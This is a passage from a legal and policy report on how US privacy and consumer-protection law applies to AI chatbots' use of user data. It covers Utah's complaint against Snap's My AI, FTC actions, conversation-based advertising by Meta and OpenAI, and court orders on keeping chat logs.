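Utah's case against Snap comes closest to this issue. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) alleges that My AI received location data even when users turned on Ghost Mode, a Snapchat setting that hides their location from friends. Snap told these users in the app that friends couldn't see their location but, according to the complaint, didn't mention there that Snap and My AI still had access to it. Snap explained this on a separate web page that the app didn't link to.

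The state argues that users would reasonably assume Ghost Mode stopped the tracking, especially as My AI presented itself as a friend. Snap could respond that the message about friends was literally true, but under a test like the FTC's, a true message can still be deceptive if what it leaves out misleads reasonable people. These are allegations, not findings, and this part of the complaint relies on the app's settings and notices rather than on My AI's own denials.

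The FTC had already referred a complaint about My AI's alleged risks and harms to young users to the Department of Justice. It announced the referral in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), published on 16 January 2025. The complaint's text wasn't public, so it is unknown whether it mentioned location.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, opposed the referral. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* that the complaint rested on a misreading of Section 5 and conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. In May 2026 the FTC's case page, *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. Snap, Inc., a corporation, Defendant*, listed only the two statements from January 2025 and no court filing. The referral has therefore produced no public ruling on what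 a chatbot may tell users about their data.

### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, it asked how the companies use or share personal information from conversations, and what they tell users about how they collect and handle data.

The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The study's report had not yet come out in June 2026, when Ferguson said it would inform the agency's enforcement strategy, according to Miller and Swift (2026) in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. He told them he had kept the number of companies small because the industry was changing so quickly.

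The FTC has since widened its scrutiny of AI companies. In July it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that provide answers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The main concern was political bias, but a policy on when a company is responsible for a chatbot's answers could also matter for false answers about user data. At the end of September, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported an investigation into several developers.

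### Advertising based on conversations

Meta announced in October 2025 that from that December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and advertisements for them. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to select advertisements. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

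In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. The company said it would match advertisements to the current conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. It also said that advertisers wouldn't see the conversations and that it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health.

Suppose an assistant had no such restrictions and wanted to advertise to Maya:

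| Advertisement | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamins, beside her question in March | Allowed even after a request to limit, if it isn't personalised and the company builds no profile | Probably needs consent, since she didn't ask for an advertisement |
| Baby clothes in May, based on memory | She can stop it with a request to limit | Needs consent |
| Baby clothes on another website, after the company sells the inference | She can opt out of the sale | Needs her signed authorisation |

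California's right to opt out of "sharing" is less useful against advertisements inside ChatGPT. The right mainly covers companies that pass data to others for advertising based on what people do across different businesses. OpenAI can use its own records to choose an advertisement without giving those records to anyone. Meta can also use a chat to choose an advertisement on Instagram, though lawyers could dispute how the definition of "sharing" applies to separately branded services.

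For ordinary subjects such as hiking, a Californian would have to rely more on the rule about reasonable expectations, and clear notices help the company here too. But if the company promised to keep health conversations out of advertising and then used them for ads, the FTC would have a fairly conventional deception case.

### Chatbot laws and court orders in 2026

Much of the new state legislation on chatbots deals with children. By June 2026 at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026). For adults, disputes about what an assistant remembers still fall mainly under general privacy and consumer laws.

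Lawsuits about other subjects can also affect stored conversations. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers suing it over copyright. The ruling was about evidence and did not address memory. For several months in 2025, another order in the same litigation required OpenAI to preserve many conversations that users had deleted.
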